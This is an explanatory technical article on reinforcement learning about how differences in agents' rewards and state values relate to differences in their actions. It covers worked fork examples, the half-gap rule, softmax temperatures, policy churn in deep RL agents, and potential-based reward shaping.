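# Differences in how agents value states and differences in how they act

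## What it means for two agents to value states differently or to act differently

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its situation, chooses an action and then observes the resulting situation. Chess programs, self-driving cars and people are all agents in this sense. All agents have some way of choosing what to do, and most also assess how good one situation is compared with another. Two agents can therefore differ in how good they judge a situation to be, or in what they do in it.

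Agents who value states differently often act differently too. A driver who dreads motorways, for example, will usually avoid them. But two drivers can also take the same exit for different reasons, one because she dreads the motorway and the other because he likes the view. And if two drivers both rate the motorway and the country road almost equally, a very small difference in their ratings may lead them to take different roads.

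The distinction comes from research on explaining trained agents' behaviour to their users. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, named valuations of states and choices of action as the two main dimensions on which agents can differ. To help people choose between agents, such as a self-driving car that puts safety first and one that gives up some safety for speed, they built a tool that shows where two agents would act differently. They added that the two dimensions are related, since different valuations "will naturally lead to different policies". The sections that follow test that expectation, which requires distinguishing at least three things that "valuation" can mean.

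### States, actions, rewards and returns

Most of the vocabulary for describing how agents value states and how they act comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and receiving numerical feedback.

A *state*, s, is a situation the agent can be in, described fully enough to decide what to do next. A photograph of the road is not a full state for a car, because it leaves out how fast anything is moving. An *action*, a, is one of the things the agent can do in that state. A *policy*, π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It gives either one action or a probability for each action in every state.

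After each step the agent receives a *reward*, a single number. The *reward function* R(s, a) fixes what that number is, and the designer uses it to define what the agent should pursue. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a state onward, with later rewards multiplied down:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, at γ = 1 all rewards count equally, and at γ = 0.9 each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by a tenth.

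The return depends on chance and on what the agent does later, so the two central definitions use an expected return. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey of the field, gives them in the standard form:

Vπ(s) = Eπ[G | s₀ = s]

Qπ(s, a) = Eπ[G | s₀ = s, a₀ = a]

The *state value* V is the agent's expected return from state s if it follows policy π. The *action value* Q is its expected return if it takes action a in state s, whether or not π would select a, and follows π from then on. The difference Q − V, called the *advantage*, measures how much better or worse it is to take action a in state s than to follow π there.

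A star marks the values that hold under the best possible policy, and these satisfy two equations (s′ is the state the agent lands in next):

V⋆(s) = maxₐ Q⋆(s, a)

Q⋆(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[V⋆(s′)]

An agent acts *greedily* if it always takes the action with the highest action value. An agent that knows the rewards, the state values and where each action leads can use the second equation to calculate its action values, and so act greedily.

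Murphy illustrates this with a column of five squares. The bottom square is the goal and gives a reward of 1 on entry. The top square ends the game with no reward. The agent starts on one of the three squares in between and can move up or down. With γ = 0.9, the three squares are worth 0.81, 0.9 and 1 from top to bottom, since each extra step from the goal multiplies the value by 0.9. From the middle square, moving down is worth 0.9 and moving up only 0.729, so a greedy agent moves down. With γ = 0, the values are 0, 0 and 1. With γ = 1, all three squares are worth 1, because the agent can always reach the goal eventually. Moving up and moving down from the middle square are then worth the same, so the agent's values don't determine which way it moves.

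All three versions of this agent pursue the same reward, yet they value the top square at 0.81, 0 and 1. A state's value also depends on the agent's policy. An agent that always moves up never collects the reward, so under its policy every square has value 0 at any discount. An agent therefore uses its values to choose actions, while the value of each state depends on the actions the agent later chooses.

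### Three things that can be called a valuation

The first candidate is the reward function, which defines what the agent pursues. Two cars value states differently in this sense if one loses points for coming close to other vehicles and the other loses points for arriving late. The use of rewards rests on what Murphy calls the reward hypothesis, the claim that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. He leaves open whether it is true, since that depends on what one means by goals and purposes. Some goals are also hard to describe as valuing states, because they concern a stretch of history. In Murphy's example, a Minecraft player has to shear a sheep to get wool, and it can be hard to tell from one state or one step whether the player has done it.

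State value differs from reward because it is a forecast of future reward. A square that gives no reward can have a high state value because of the rewards an agent can reach from it. An agent's estimate of a state value can also be wrong, whereas a reward function can't be wrong when it is taken as the definition of the goal. Agents with identical reward functions can hold different estimates because they discount future rewards differently, plan to act differently, or have learned different amounts. Amitai and Amir trained two agents to play the arcade game Frogger with the same rewards, one for 2,000 episodes and one for 1,000. Although both agents had the same goal, the first averaged about 110,000 points and the second about 50,000.

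Amitai and Amir use "valuations" to mean state values. Their agents act greedily, and they take the value of a state to be the highest action value the agent assigns there. They stress that these values are each agent's own estimates, not necessarily the true values, and that two agents' estimates may not be on the same scale.

The remaining candidate, a *fitted utility*, comes from an outside observer, who records an agent's choices and looks for numbers that would account for them. This is the usual approach with language models, which need not contain any table of state values to read off. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), researchers fitted utilities to models' choices between pairs of outcomes. They used a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve, so that some inconsistency in the choices does no harm. The probability that the model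 picks x over y is the probability that the draw for x comes out higher. If the draws are independent, with means μ and variances σ², that is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. How well the curve fits indicates how coherent the preferences are, and the researchers found that larger models had more coherent ones, with fewer cycles of the kind "x over y, y over z, z over x".

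*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) replicated this procedure with 136 to 168 outcomes in each domain, fitting each set of utilities to a median of roughly 9,100 forced choices. The researchers showed every pair in both orders and counted an unreadable answer as half a vote for each side. They also shifted the results so that the average utility was zero, which makes the zero point a convention. As a check, they found that saving more members of the same country, religion or animal species almost always got a higher utility (the average rank correlation was 0.9998). The utilities are therefore orderly, but they summarise answers to questions about outcomes, and the fit cannot show whether the same model works towards those outcomes when it has a task to do.

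Mixing up the three senses has consequences in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chat models. People compare two samples of behaviour, and developers fit a function to these comparisons and use it as a reward function. The usual assumption is that people favour whichever sample collected more reward. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue that people instead judge by how far the behaviour fell short of the best available. In their example, two short paths each have two steps with a reward of −1 per step, so both total −2. One path is the best possible, while the other leaves the agent 4 points worse off than the best behaviour would have. The usual assumption implies that people would be indifferent between the two paths, but hardly anyone would be.

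If people do judge this way, the fitted function approximates the optimal advantage, Q⋆ − V⋆, and calling it a reward function is a mistake. In the column of squares, at γ = 0.9, moving down has an advantage of 0 from every square, while moving up has an advantage of −0.81, −0.171 or −0.19, again from top to bottom. If someone treats these numbers as rewards and computes state values from them, every square gets a value of 0, because the best move always has an advantage of 0. Moving down is still the right choice everywhere, so the policy is unchanged, but the differences in value between squares are gone. Knox and colleagues prove that this holds generally for the exact advantage, which they connect to potential shaping, a change to rewards that shifts state values but preserves the ranking of actions. Developers learn only an approximation of the advantage, and its errors can change which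 policy is best.

Two agents can also have different preferences but give a state a similar value. In *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021) objected that earlier comparisons, including Amitai and Amir's, treated every disagreement as a sign that one agent was less able. They studied a car that has to merge into an occupied lane. A safety-minded agent can merge behind the other vehicle and a speed-minded one can merge ahead of it, and both can be competent drivers. Gajcin, Nair and colleagues count a disagreement as one of preference if it meets three conditions: the agents give the state a similar value, they are confident in their different actions, and some steps later each agent values the state it has reached about as highly as the other values its own.

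Here the reward functions and actions differ, but the state values nearly match. This can happen because a state value measures how good the best action is without identifying that action. If one agent rates "ahead" at 0.9 and "behind" at 0.3, and the other rates them the other way round, both value the state at 0.9. The inference Gajcin and colleagues draw seems to conflict with Amitai and Amir's expectation. Amitai and Amir expect that *similar* state values help to show that two agents have different preferences, and that a large gap between the values the agents give to the states they end up in suggests that one of them is simply worse at the task.

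### Three agents at a fork

An invented example separates valuation, meaning state value, from action more clearly. Agents A, B and C stand at a fork where the left and right roads lead to different states. The roads are equally hard to travel, and each always leads to its intended state. The agents act greedily, so each takes the road to the state it values most. The table also includes a third road, which is closed at first.

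| Agent | Left | Right | Third | Choice with two roads | Choice with three roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 4 | Left | Left |
| B | 3 | 2 | 4 | Left | Third |
| C | 2.4 | 2.6 | 4 | Right | Third |

With two roads open, A and B differ by 7 points in how they value the left state, but both go left. B and C never differ by more than 0.6 points on any state, but they take different roads. The size of a difference in valuation is therefore a poor guide to whether it matters for action. It matters when it changes which state an agent values most, as the small difference between B and C does.

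The third road leads to a state that all three agents value at 4. When it opens, the agents still value the first two states as they did before, but B and C, who had chosen different roads, both take the new one. A, who had chosen the same road as B, now takes a different road from both of them.

A and B value the states differently, but this can't be established from the two states at the original fork alone. For those two, A could be using the same values as B in other units, because multiplying B's numbers by 8 and subtracting 14 gives A's numbers (8 × 3 − 14 = 10 and 8 × 2 − 14 = 2). Some such conversion exists for any two agents who rank a pair of states the same way. The third state rules out this explanation, because the same conversion turns B's 4 into 18, while A values that state at 4.

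The worry about units is still fair, and it applies to B and C too. Amitai and Amir address it by rescaling each agent's action values so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Rescaling the values of the two states at the original fork in the same way makes A and B identical, at 1 for left and 0 for right, while C becomes 0 for left and 1 for right. B and C were close before, but are now as far apart as the scale permits. With the third state included, they match on that state and differ by half the scale on the left one. So "nearly equal" means little unless the scale and the states are specified. If two agents share a reward function, as the example assumes, their raw values are in the same units, and a gap of 0.6 can reasonably count as small beside a gap of 7.

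Amitai and Amir define a *disagreement state* purely by action, as any state in which π₁(s) ≠ π₂(s), and use values only afterwards, to rank the disagreements by importance. The two-road fork is therefore a disagreement state for B and C but not for A and B. The expectation that different valuations lead to different policies fails as a strict rule, because it fails for A and B. It may still hold as a rule of thumb for the agents people actually train, which is an empirical question. The fork gives an example of each of the four possible cases.

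| Valuations | Actions | Example | How it comes about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same | Same | B and C, three roads | Both put the same state clearly on top |
| Nearly the same | Different | B and C, two roads | The states are so close in value that a small difference reverses their order |
| Different | Same | A and B, two roads | A large difference leaves the same state on top |
| Different | Different | A and C, two roads | The difference changes which state is on top |

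## How valuations turn into actions, and how equal valuations can give different actions

A state value doesn't tell an agent what to do, because it belongs to a situation and the agent has to choose between actions. An agent that knows the rewards and the probability P(s′ | s, a) of landing in each possible next state s′ can first turn its state values into action values:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

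This is the equation for Q⋆ from the previous section, with the average over next states written out and the agent's own values in place of the optimal ones. If travelling gives no reward and γ is 1, then at the fork where agents A, B and C choose a road, each agent values a road as much as the state at its end. A therefore values the left road at 10 and the right road at 2.

Many trained agents skip this calculation and learn action values directly from experience, so they don't need to know the rewards or the next states in advance. In temporal-difference learning, for example, an agent corrects each prediction of its return using the reward it then receives and its next prediction. According to *An Analysis of Action-Value Temporal-Difference Methods That Learn State Values* (Daley, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025), the vast majority of temporal-difference methods for choosing actions learn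 a single action-value function and no separate state values.

The last step goes from action values to a choice. A greedy agent simply takes the best action, while a softmax agent takes each action with a probability that rises with its value:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all actions b, so that the probabilities add up to 1, and τ (tau) is the temperature. With two roads the formula reduces to

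P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Q(left) − Q(right))/τ))

A softmax agent's probability of choosing one of two actions depends only on the difference between their values divided by the temperature. At a very low temperature, the agent almost always chooses the action with the higher value, and at a very high temperature, it chooses almost at random.

### The half-gap rule

A simple condition guarantees that two greedy agents choose the same action. Suppose that agents 1 and 2 differ by at most e in the value they give to any action in state s:

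|Q₁(s, a) − Q₂(s, a)| ≤ e for every action a

Agent 1's *action gap* in s is the difference between its best and second-best action values there. If this gap is larger than 2e, agent 2 chooses the same action as agent 1.

To see why, call agent 1's best action a₁ and let b be any other action. Agent 2 may value a₁ up to e lower than agent 1 does, and b up to e higher. Together these differences can close a gap of 2e at most, so a larger gap leaves a₁ ahead:

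Q₂(s, a₁) ≥ Q₁(s, a₁) − e > Q₁(s, b) + e ≥ Q₂(s, b)

The agents therefore make the same choice if their values differ by less than half the gap. The gap can be either agent's, because the argument also works with the agents swapped.

At the fork, B values the two roads at 3 and 2, a gap of 1. C values them at 2.4 and 2.6, a gap of 0.2, so e is 0.6 and 2e is 1.2. Both gaps are too small for the rule to apply, and the two agents choose differently. C values B's favourite road 0.6 lower than B does and the other road 0.6 higher, which is the most disruptive difference an e of 0.6 allows.

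When the third road opens, both agents value it at 4. B's gap is still 1, but C's is now 1.4, because its second-best road is worth 2.6. B's gap is too small to guarantee that the agents agree, but C's exceeds 1.2, so the rule guarantees that both take the third road.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A and B differ by 7 on the left road, so the rule would require a gap above 14. A's gap is 8 and B's is 1, yet both go left. The rule doesn't predict this agreement because it counts every difference in value as one that could change the choice, even a difference that puts the favourite road further ahead.

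Adding a constant to all of one agent's action values can let the rule detect more cases of agreement. Adding 3.5 to both of B's action values makes them 6.5 and 5.5, which can't affect B's choice. A and B now differ by 3.5 on each road, and A's gap of 8 exceeds 2 × 3.5 = 7, so the rule applies. With two actions and no ties, the best shift lets the rule detect every case of agreement. No shift helps with B and C on two roads, because B values one road more than C does and the other less.

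Two softmax agents can act differently on any occasion, so it is more useful to compare their action probabilities than their individual actions. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove a counterpart of the half-gap rule. They measure the difference between two policies by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Their theorem implies that if two agents share a temperature τ and their action values differ by at most e, the divergence is at most 2e/τ. One e/τ comes from the difference in the chosen action's value, and the other from the difference in the softmax denominators.

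This bound has no threshold at which agreement suddenly breaks down. B and C show how much the temperature matters:

| Temperature | B goes left | C goes left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 12% |
| 1 | 73% | 45% |
| 8 | 53% | 49% |

Their values are the same in every row. A high temperature makes B and C behave alike because it makes both less sensitive to their values.

### How actions change state values

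Actions influence values as well as the other way round, because the value of a state is the average of its action values, weighted by how often the agent takes each action:

V(s) = Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a)

Suppose that agent D has the same rewards as A and does exactly what A does after the fork, but at the fork goes right 30% of the time. D still values the states at the ends of the roads at 10 and 2. The fork is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 to D, while it is worth 10 to A, who always goes left. This gap of 2.4 comes entirely from how they act at the fork, but an observer who saw only the fork's two values might conclude that A and D want different things.

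The effect can be much larger when an agent faces the same choice repeatedly. A test problem by Daley and colleagues has four states, and every action leads to one of them at random. The first action always gives a reward of 1, and the others give nothing. With 18 actions and γ = 0.99, an agent that picks actions uniformly at random values every state at about 5.6, while one that always takes the first action values every state at 100.

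The *performance difference lemma*, from Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, gives the general relation between a difference in actions and a difference in return. For two policies π₁ and π₂ in the same environment, with the same rewards,

V₂(s₀) − V₁(s₀) = 1/(1 − γ) × E[Adv₁(s, a)]

- V₂(s₀) − V₁(s₀) is the extra return that π₂ earns from the starting state s₀. Both are actual expected returns, not an agent's estimates.
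- Adv₁(s, a) is the advantage of action a under π₁, Q₁(s, a) − V₁(s).
- E is an average over the states that π₂ visits and the actions that π₂ takes in them. A visit after t steps has a weight proportional to γᵗ, so early visits count for more.
- 1/(1 − γ) is the sum 1 + γ + γ² + …, which turns an average per step into a total.

The proof switches from π₁ to π₂ one step at a time. Following π₂ for one step and then π₁ changes the return by the expected advantage of that step. Following π₂ for a second step adds that step's expected advantage, discounted once, and so on. In the limit the agent follows π₂ throughout, and the total change is the discounted sum of these expected advantages.

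In the problem with 18 actions, the first action has an advantage of 1 − 1/18 ≈ 0.944 for the random agent. Multiplying by 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 gives 94.4, which is the difference between 100 and 5.6. At the fork, γ is 1, so 1/(1 − γ) is undefined, but it isn't needed because there is only one decision. For A, going right has an advantage of 2 − 10 = −8. D goes right 30% of the time, which gives 0.3 × −8 = −2.4.

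The lemma also shows why counting disagreements is a poor way to judge their importance. Two policies can choose different actions in every state and still get the same return, if the two actions are equally good in each state. Policies that differ in only one state can get very different returns if they visit that state often and one of the actions is much worse than the other.

### What inaccurate values can cost

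An agent that acts greedily on inaccurate values may choose worse actions than an agent that knows the optimal values V⋆. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, limit the damage. They assume a finite number of states and actions, an endless task with γ below 1, and an agent that knows the rewards and the next-state probabilities. If the agent's estimate is within δ of V⋆(s) in every state, then in every state

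V⋆(s) − V(s) ≤ 2γδ/(1 − γ)

where V(s) is the return the agent actually gets. The bound is slightly tighter than an earlier one by Bertsekas, by a factor of γ.

The numerator follows from the half-gap rule. An error of δ in the state values produces an error of at most γδ in the action values, because the agent discounts the next state by γ. The agent can therefore prefer a wrong action only if that action's true value is within 2γδ of the best action's, so each mistake loses at most 2γδ. The performance difference lemma shows that losses of this size at every step add up to at most 2γδ/(1 − γ). Singh and Yee prove the bound differently, by looking at the state with the largest loss. They also show that if the agent learns action values with errors of up to δ, the limit becomes 2δ/(1 − γ).

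So two agents whose estimates are both within δ of V⋆ can act differently in many states, but their returns from any state can't differ by more than the bound. The bound gets looser as γ approaches 1. With δ = 1, it is 18 at γ = 0.9 and 198 at γ = 0.99.

A small example reaches the bound on policy loss exactly. *Upper bounds on policy loss*, a set of lecture notes, calls the bound quite likely loose, which may be right for typical tasks. In the example, γ = 0.9. In state 1 the agent can stay, for a reward of −1.8 per step, or leave for state 2, where it remains forever. Leaving and remaining in state 2 both give zero reward, so the optimal value of both states is 0. Suppose the agent estimates state 1 at +1 and state 2 at −1, an error of 1 in each. It then calculates −1.8 + 0.9 = −0.9 for staying and 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 for leaving. If it always breaks the tie by staying, it loses 1.8 per step,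 for a discounted total of 18.

An agent can also fail completely while losing little return, as Singh and Yee warn. In the column of squares from the previous section, the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the bottom. At γ = 0.1, the starting square furthest from the goal, of the three, is worth only 0.01. An agent that starts there and never reaches the goal therefore loses just 0.01.

### Why agents with equal values act differently

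The simplest reason agents with identical values can act differently is a tie. If two actions share the highest value, the action gap is 0 and the half-gap rule gives no guarantee. Singh and Yee let a greedy policy break ties arbitrarily, so two agents can both be greedy on the same values and never choose the same action in a state where actions tie.

Two softmax agents with the same values can act differently even when no actions are tied. With A's values, an agent at temperature 1 goes left 99.97% of the time, because 1/(1 + exp(−8)) ≈ 0.9997. At temperature 8 it goes left only 73% of the time, because 1/(1 + exp(−1)) ≈ 0.73. B goes left exactly as often at temperature 1, because the probability depends only on the gap in value divided by the temperature, and both 8/8 and 1/1 equal 1.

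Exploration is another source of randomness. Many agents act greedily most of the time but choose an action at random on a fixed share of steps, to find out whether other actions are better than they seem. If an agent with A's values chooses at random on 10% of steps, it goes right on 5% of its visits. It would do the same if the right road were worth −1,000, whereas a softmax agent would then almost never go right.

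Agents can also differ in how far they look ahead. Suppose two agents both estimate the left state at 5 and the right state at 4. Each state leads to one further state, which both agents estimate at 5 on the left and 9 on the right. There are no rewards on the way and γ is 1. An agent that looks one step ahead goes left, while one that looks two steps ahead goes right. This can happen only because the estimates are inconsistent, since a state that leads to one worth 9 should itself be worth at least 9. With exact optimal values, looking one step ahead is enough to choose the best action.

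However, looking further ahead can make some learning methods less reliable. *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2018) considers agents that move only part of the way from their current policy towards a greedy one. With one-step lookahead and exact values, each such move leaves the policy at least as good as before. With multi-step lookahead, this is guaranteed only if the move is large enough.

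Finally, agents that value states equally can differ in how easily they reach them. Suppose an agent has A's values for all three states at the fork, but gets lost on the left road four times in five and ends up in the right-hand state. For this agent the left road is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6, so it takes the third road, which is worth 4. An agent that mistakenly believed it would get lost this often would make the same choice. An observer could think that either agent values the left state less than A does.

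### Policy churn

Trained neural networks offer a large-scale example of small changes in values altering actions. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied DoubleDQN and R2D2, two agents that learn action values with a deep network, on 15 Atari games. Such agents learn through millions of small updates to the network. The researchers compared the network just before and just after an update, using states from the agent's stored experience, and counted those in which the greedy action had changed.

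A single update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2. An agent of this type makes about ten million updates during training, so at roughly 10% per update, its greedy action changes about a million times in the average state. Each update still changed the greedy action in around 5% of states late in training, when scores had stopped improving.

In an informal survey, Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners, including three inventors of the original DQN agent, how many updates it takes to change the greedy action in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000 updates, but the measured figure was about 1.

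The researchers then tested several possible causes.

| Suspected cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Some actions have the same effect | Give the agent all 18 Atari actions, or three copies of each | Churn changed little, and most switches were between actions that weren't equivalent |
| Small action gaps | Use Advantage Learning, a method that lowers the values of inferior actions | Churn fell substantially as the gaps grew |
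| The training data keep shifting | Fix the source of the data partway through training | Churn stayed high |
| The learning targets keep shifting | Train on observed returns instead of the network's own predictions | Churn stayed at a similar level |
| The network is deep | Freeze parts of the network, in the extreme case leaving only a linear function to train | Churn fell dramatically in the linear case |

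Schaul and colleagues conclude that churn probably requires both noisy learning and a network in which each update can affect every state and action. In a deep network, an update based on a few dozen examples also shifts the values of states outside that batch. Where the action gap is small, a small shift is enough to change which action has the highest estimated value. Advantage Learning changes the learning method as well as the gaps, so testing it doesn't by itself isolate the effect of the gaps.

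A smaller experiment supports the same explanation. In Catch, a toy game in which a paddle must catch a falling ball, the researchers could calculate the optimal values exactly. Well after the agent had learned to play perfectly, most of the remaining churn was in states where the optimal action gap was zero. In states where its choice mattered, the agent changed its action less and less often.

The greedy action can change often even without a neural network. Schaul and colleagues describe an agent with two actions of nearly equal value that updates its two estimates in turn. Suppose the estimates start at 0 and 0.05, both true values are 1, and each update covers a tenth of the remaining distance. The first estimate rises to 0.1 and overtakes the second. The second then rises to 0.145 and overtakes the first, which rises to 0.19 and overtakes it again. Every update changes the greedy action,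 although the estimates never differ by more than 0.1.

Agents can still play well because many of the switches reduce their return only slightly or not at all. In Pong, for instance, the paddle's movement often doesn't matter while the ball is far away. In terms of the performance difference lemma, the new action has an advantage close to zero.

Churn can help an agent learn, because an agent whose greedy action keeps changing tries many different things. DoubleDQN still learned well in many games when the researchers removed its random exploration after an initial phase. To reduce churn in the agent's behaviour, they also had it act on an older copy of the network, refreshed only every 120,000 frames. This sometimes lowered its scores, and making both changes together often made performance collapse.

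Later research has mostly treated churn as a problem to reduce. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) measured changes in both values and actions. In the game Breakout, both grew as updates accumulated. Tang and Berseth argue that changes in values lead to changes in actions, and that both then distort the next updates, causing further changes. They also found churn in PPO, TD3 and SAC, which train one network to estimate values and another to choose actions, instead of acting greedily on the values.

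Their remedy, CHAIN, penalises the network for changing its outputs on a separate batch of states during an update. It reduced churn and usually improved performance. For example, it raised the average final score of a PPO agent with enlarged networks from about 3,000 to 4,900 on a task in which a simulated four-legged robot learns to walk. On one maze task, however, the version that limited changes in actions scored slightly lower than the original method.

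This can be consistent with the finding that churn helps exploration. Schaul and colleagues got most of the exploration benefit when they refreshed the network used for acting only about once every 1,000 updates. An agent could therefore lose a good deal of churn without harm, and CHAIN reduces churn without eliminating it.

Churn may also make it harder for agents to keep learning. In *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) studied agents that face a series of changing tasks and gradually lose the ability to adapt. Churn increased as the agents lost this ability, and reducing churn helped counter one of the network changes that accompany the loss. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* addresses the same problem by changing the network's structure instead of the training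 method.

All this work compares versions of one agent at different moments. Hussing and colleagues instead compared agents trained separately with the same rewards and training method but different random starting points. Across 18 simulated movement tasks, the standard methods achieved high returns, but the resulting policies differed greatly. In a task where a simulated cheetah has to run, one agent began with a small hop, another walked at first, and a third made a medium-sized hop and then a larger jump. These agents had the same valuation in the sense of reward, but their estimated action values could still differ, so the comparison doesn't show that identical estimates led to different gaits.

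The researchers then used their theorem to make separate runs more alike. Their method raises the temperature in states where the action values are uncertain and lowers it as learning settles. A single run has no access to the values from other runs, so the method trains two value networks and uses the disagreement between them as a substitute. This reduced the divergence between policies by about two orders of magnitude, with little or no loss of return at well-chosen settings. The agents' actual movements also became more similar, so the lower divergence did not come only from making every policy more random. The settings that gave the greatest similarity reduced return by about 5% with one base method and more than 10% with the other.

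## How different valuations can give the same actions

Here, an agent's "valuation" means its reward function and the state values that follow from it. Agents A and B have different valuations but take the same road at the fork, until a third road opens and they choose differently. Some other differences in valuation never change what an agent does, whichever roads are open. They come from changes to the reward function that shift the state values without changing any comparison between actions.

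### Potential shaping

Designers often add extra rewards to help an agent learn, such as a small bonus for each step towards a distant goal. This can go wrong, because the agent may learn to collect bonuses instead of reaching the goal. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell introduced *potential shaping*, a type of extra reward that avoids the problem. The designer gives each state s a number φ(s), called its *potential*, and replaces the reward for moving from s to s′ with

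R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Rewards now depend on the next state, s′, as well as on s and a. The potentials can be any numbers, as long as every state that ends the task has a potential of 0.

On a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the extra rewards add up to

(γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)) + γ(γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)) + γ²(γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)) + …

The term γφ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The same happens to γ²φ(s₂) and every later term. Only −φ(s₀) survives, because the last potential is 0 if the task ends, and discounting shrinks it to nothing if the task goes on forever. Shaping therefore lowers the return of every path from a state by that state's potential, whatever the agent does on the way. State values and action values are averages of such returns, so for any policy π

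V′π(s) = Vπ(s) − φ(s)

Q′π(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) − φ(s)

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) lists these results and their direct consequence, that the advantages, Q − V, don't change. All the action values in a state move by the same amount, so a greedy agent still chooses the same action and a softmax agent keeps the same action probabilities.

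*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) describes potential shaping as a gradient, which can be pictured as the slope of a hill. A walker who returns to her starting point has climbed exactly as far as she has descended. Similarly, without discounting, the extra rewards from shaping add up to zero around any closed loop, so an agent can't gain from them by going in circles. The paper calls reward functions equivalent in a strong sense if they have the same optimal policies under any transition probabilities, and shaped rewards are equivalent to the original rewards in this sense.

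*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) credits Ng, Harada and Russell with proving that, for any addition to the reward other than potential shaping, there are some rewards and some environment for which the original and modified rewards have no optimal policy in common.

Even raising every reward by the same amount is harmless only if the task never ends. It is then a form of potential shaping, since a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state adds c to every reward. With γ = 0.9, a potential of −10 everywhere adds 1 to each reward and raises every state value by 10. If the task can end, the end state must keep a potential of 0, so the final step needs an extra 10 instead of an extra 1. Suppose a designer adds only 1 to the reward for every move, including the final one, in the column of squares from the first section. An agent next to the goal then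 gets 2 for entering it, but can get a discounted total of 10 by wandering between the squares forever.

### A worked example at the fork

Suppose A's values at the fork come from the rewards for leaving each state. Leaving the left state gives a reward of 10, leaving the right state gives 2, and both exits lead to the end. Travelling to either state gives no reward, and γ is 1. Agent E has the same rewards plus potential shaping, with a potential of 0 at the fork and at the end, 9 at the left state and −5 at the right state.

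| Step | A's reward | Change in potential | E's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork to left | 0 | 9 − 0 = 9 | 9 |
| Left to end | 10 | 0 − 9 = −9 | 1 |
| Fork to right | 0 | −5 − 0 = −5 | −5 |
| Right to end | 2 | 0 − (−5) = 5 | 7 |

Once E has reached one of the two states, only the reward for leaving remains. E therefore values the left state at 1 and the right state at 7, while A values them at 10 and 2. The agents rank the states in opposite orders. At the fork, however, E compares the total reward along each path, which is 9 + 1 = 10 on the left and −5 + 7 = 2 on the right, so it goes left, as A does.

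An observer who saw only E's state values would predict the wrong road. The order of the state values predicts the agent's choice only if the agent gets the same reward for reaching each state, as A does. E gets most of the left road's reward on arrival, so little reward remains to be collected afterwards.

Shaping can produce any state values, provided the end keeps its value of 0. To give each state a new value W(s), a designer can set φ(s) = V(s) − W(s). An observer who doesn't know the rewards therefore can't rule out any policy from a list of state values. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, mentions the extreme case in which the potential equals the optimal value function. Each action's expected reward then equals its optimal advantage, so every optimal state value becomes 0, as in the column of squares when advantages served as rewards.

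The derivation above concerns exact values, but a similar result holds while an agent is still learning. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives shaped rewards with one that receives the original rewards but starts with action values based on the potential. The two learners make the same updates throughout, and for a broad class of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable. Their action values always differ by the state's potential, which is the same for every action in that state. Shaping can therefore help an agent in the same way that good initial values would.

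Researchers still rely on the theorem when they want to influence learning without changing the goal. For example, *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) builds an extra reward from a learned distance between states. The extra reward is a difference in potential, so the proof that it preserves the optimal policy takes only a few lines.

### Other changes to rewards

Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number c multiplies all values by c. The ranking of actions stays the same, so a greedy agent behaves as before. A softmax agent changes its behaviour unless its temperature is also multiplied by c. For example, if A's rewards are divided by 8, its action gap at the fork falls from 8 to 1, and at temperature 1 it goes left only as often as B does.

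Scaling and shaping together explain why A and B agree when only two roads are open. If B's rewards are multiplied by 8 and a potential of 14 is added everywhere except at the end, B's values for the left and right states become the same as A's.

Rewards can also change without affecting any state value. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. The reward is 4 for reaching one and 6 for reaching the other. Changing these rewards to 0 and 10 keeps the average at 5, so every action value stays the same. Skalse and colleagues call this *S′-redistribution*, where S′ stands for the next state. It also allows any change to the reward for a step that can't happen, because that reward has no weight in the average. It requires rewards that depend on the next state, so it doesn't apply to rewards of the form R(s, a).

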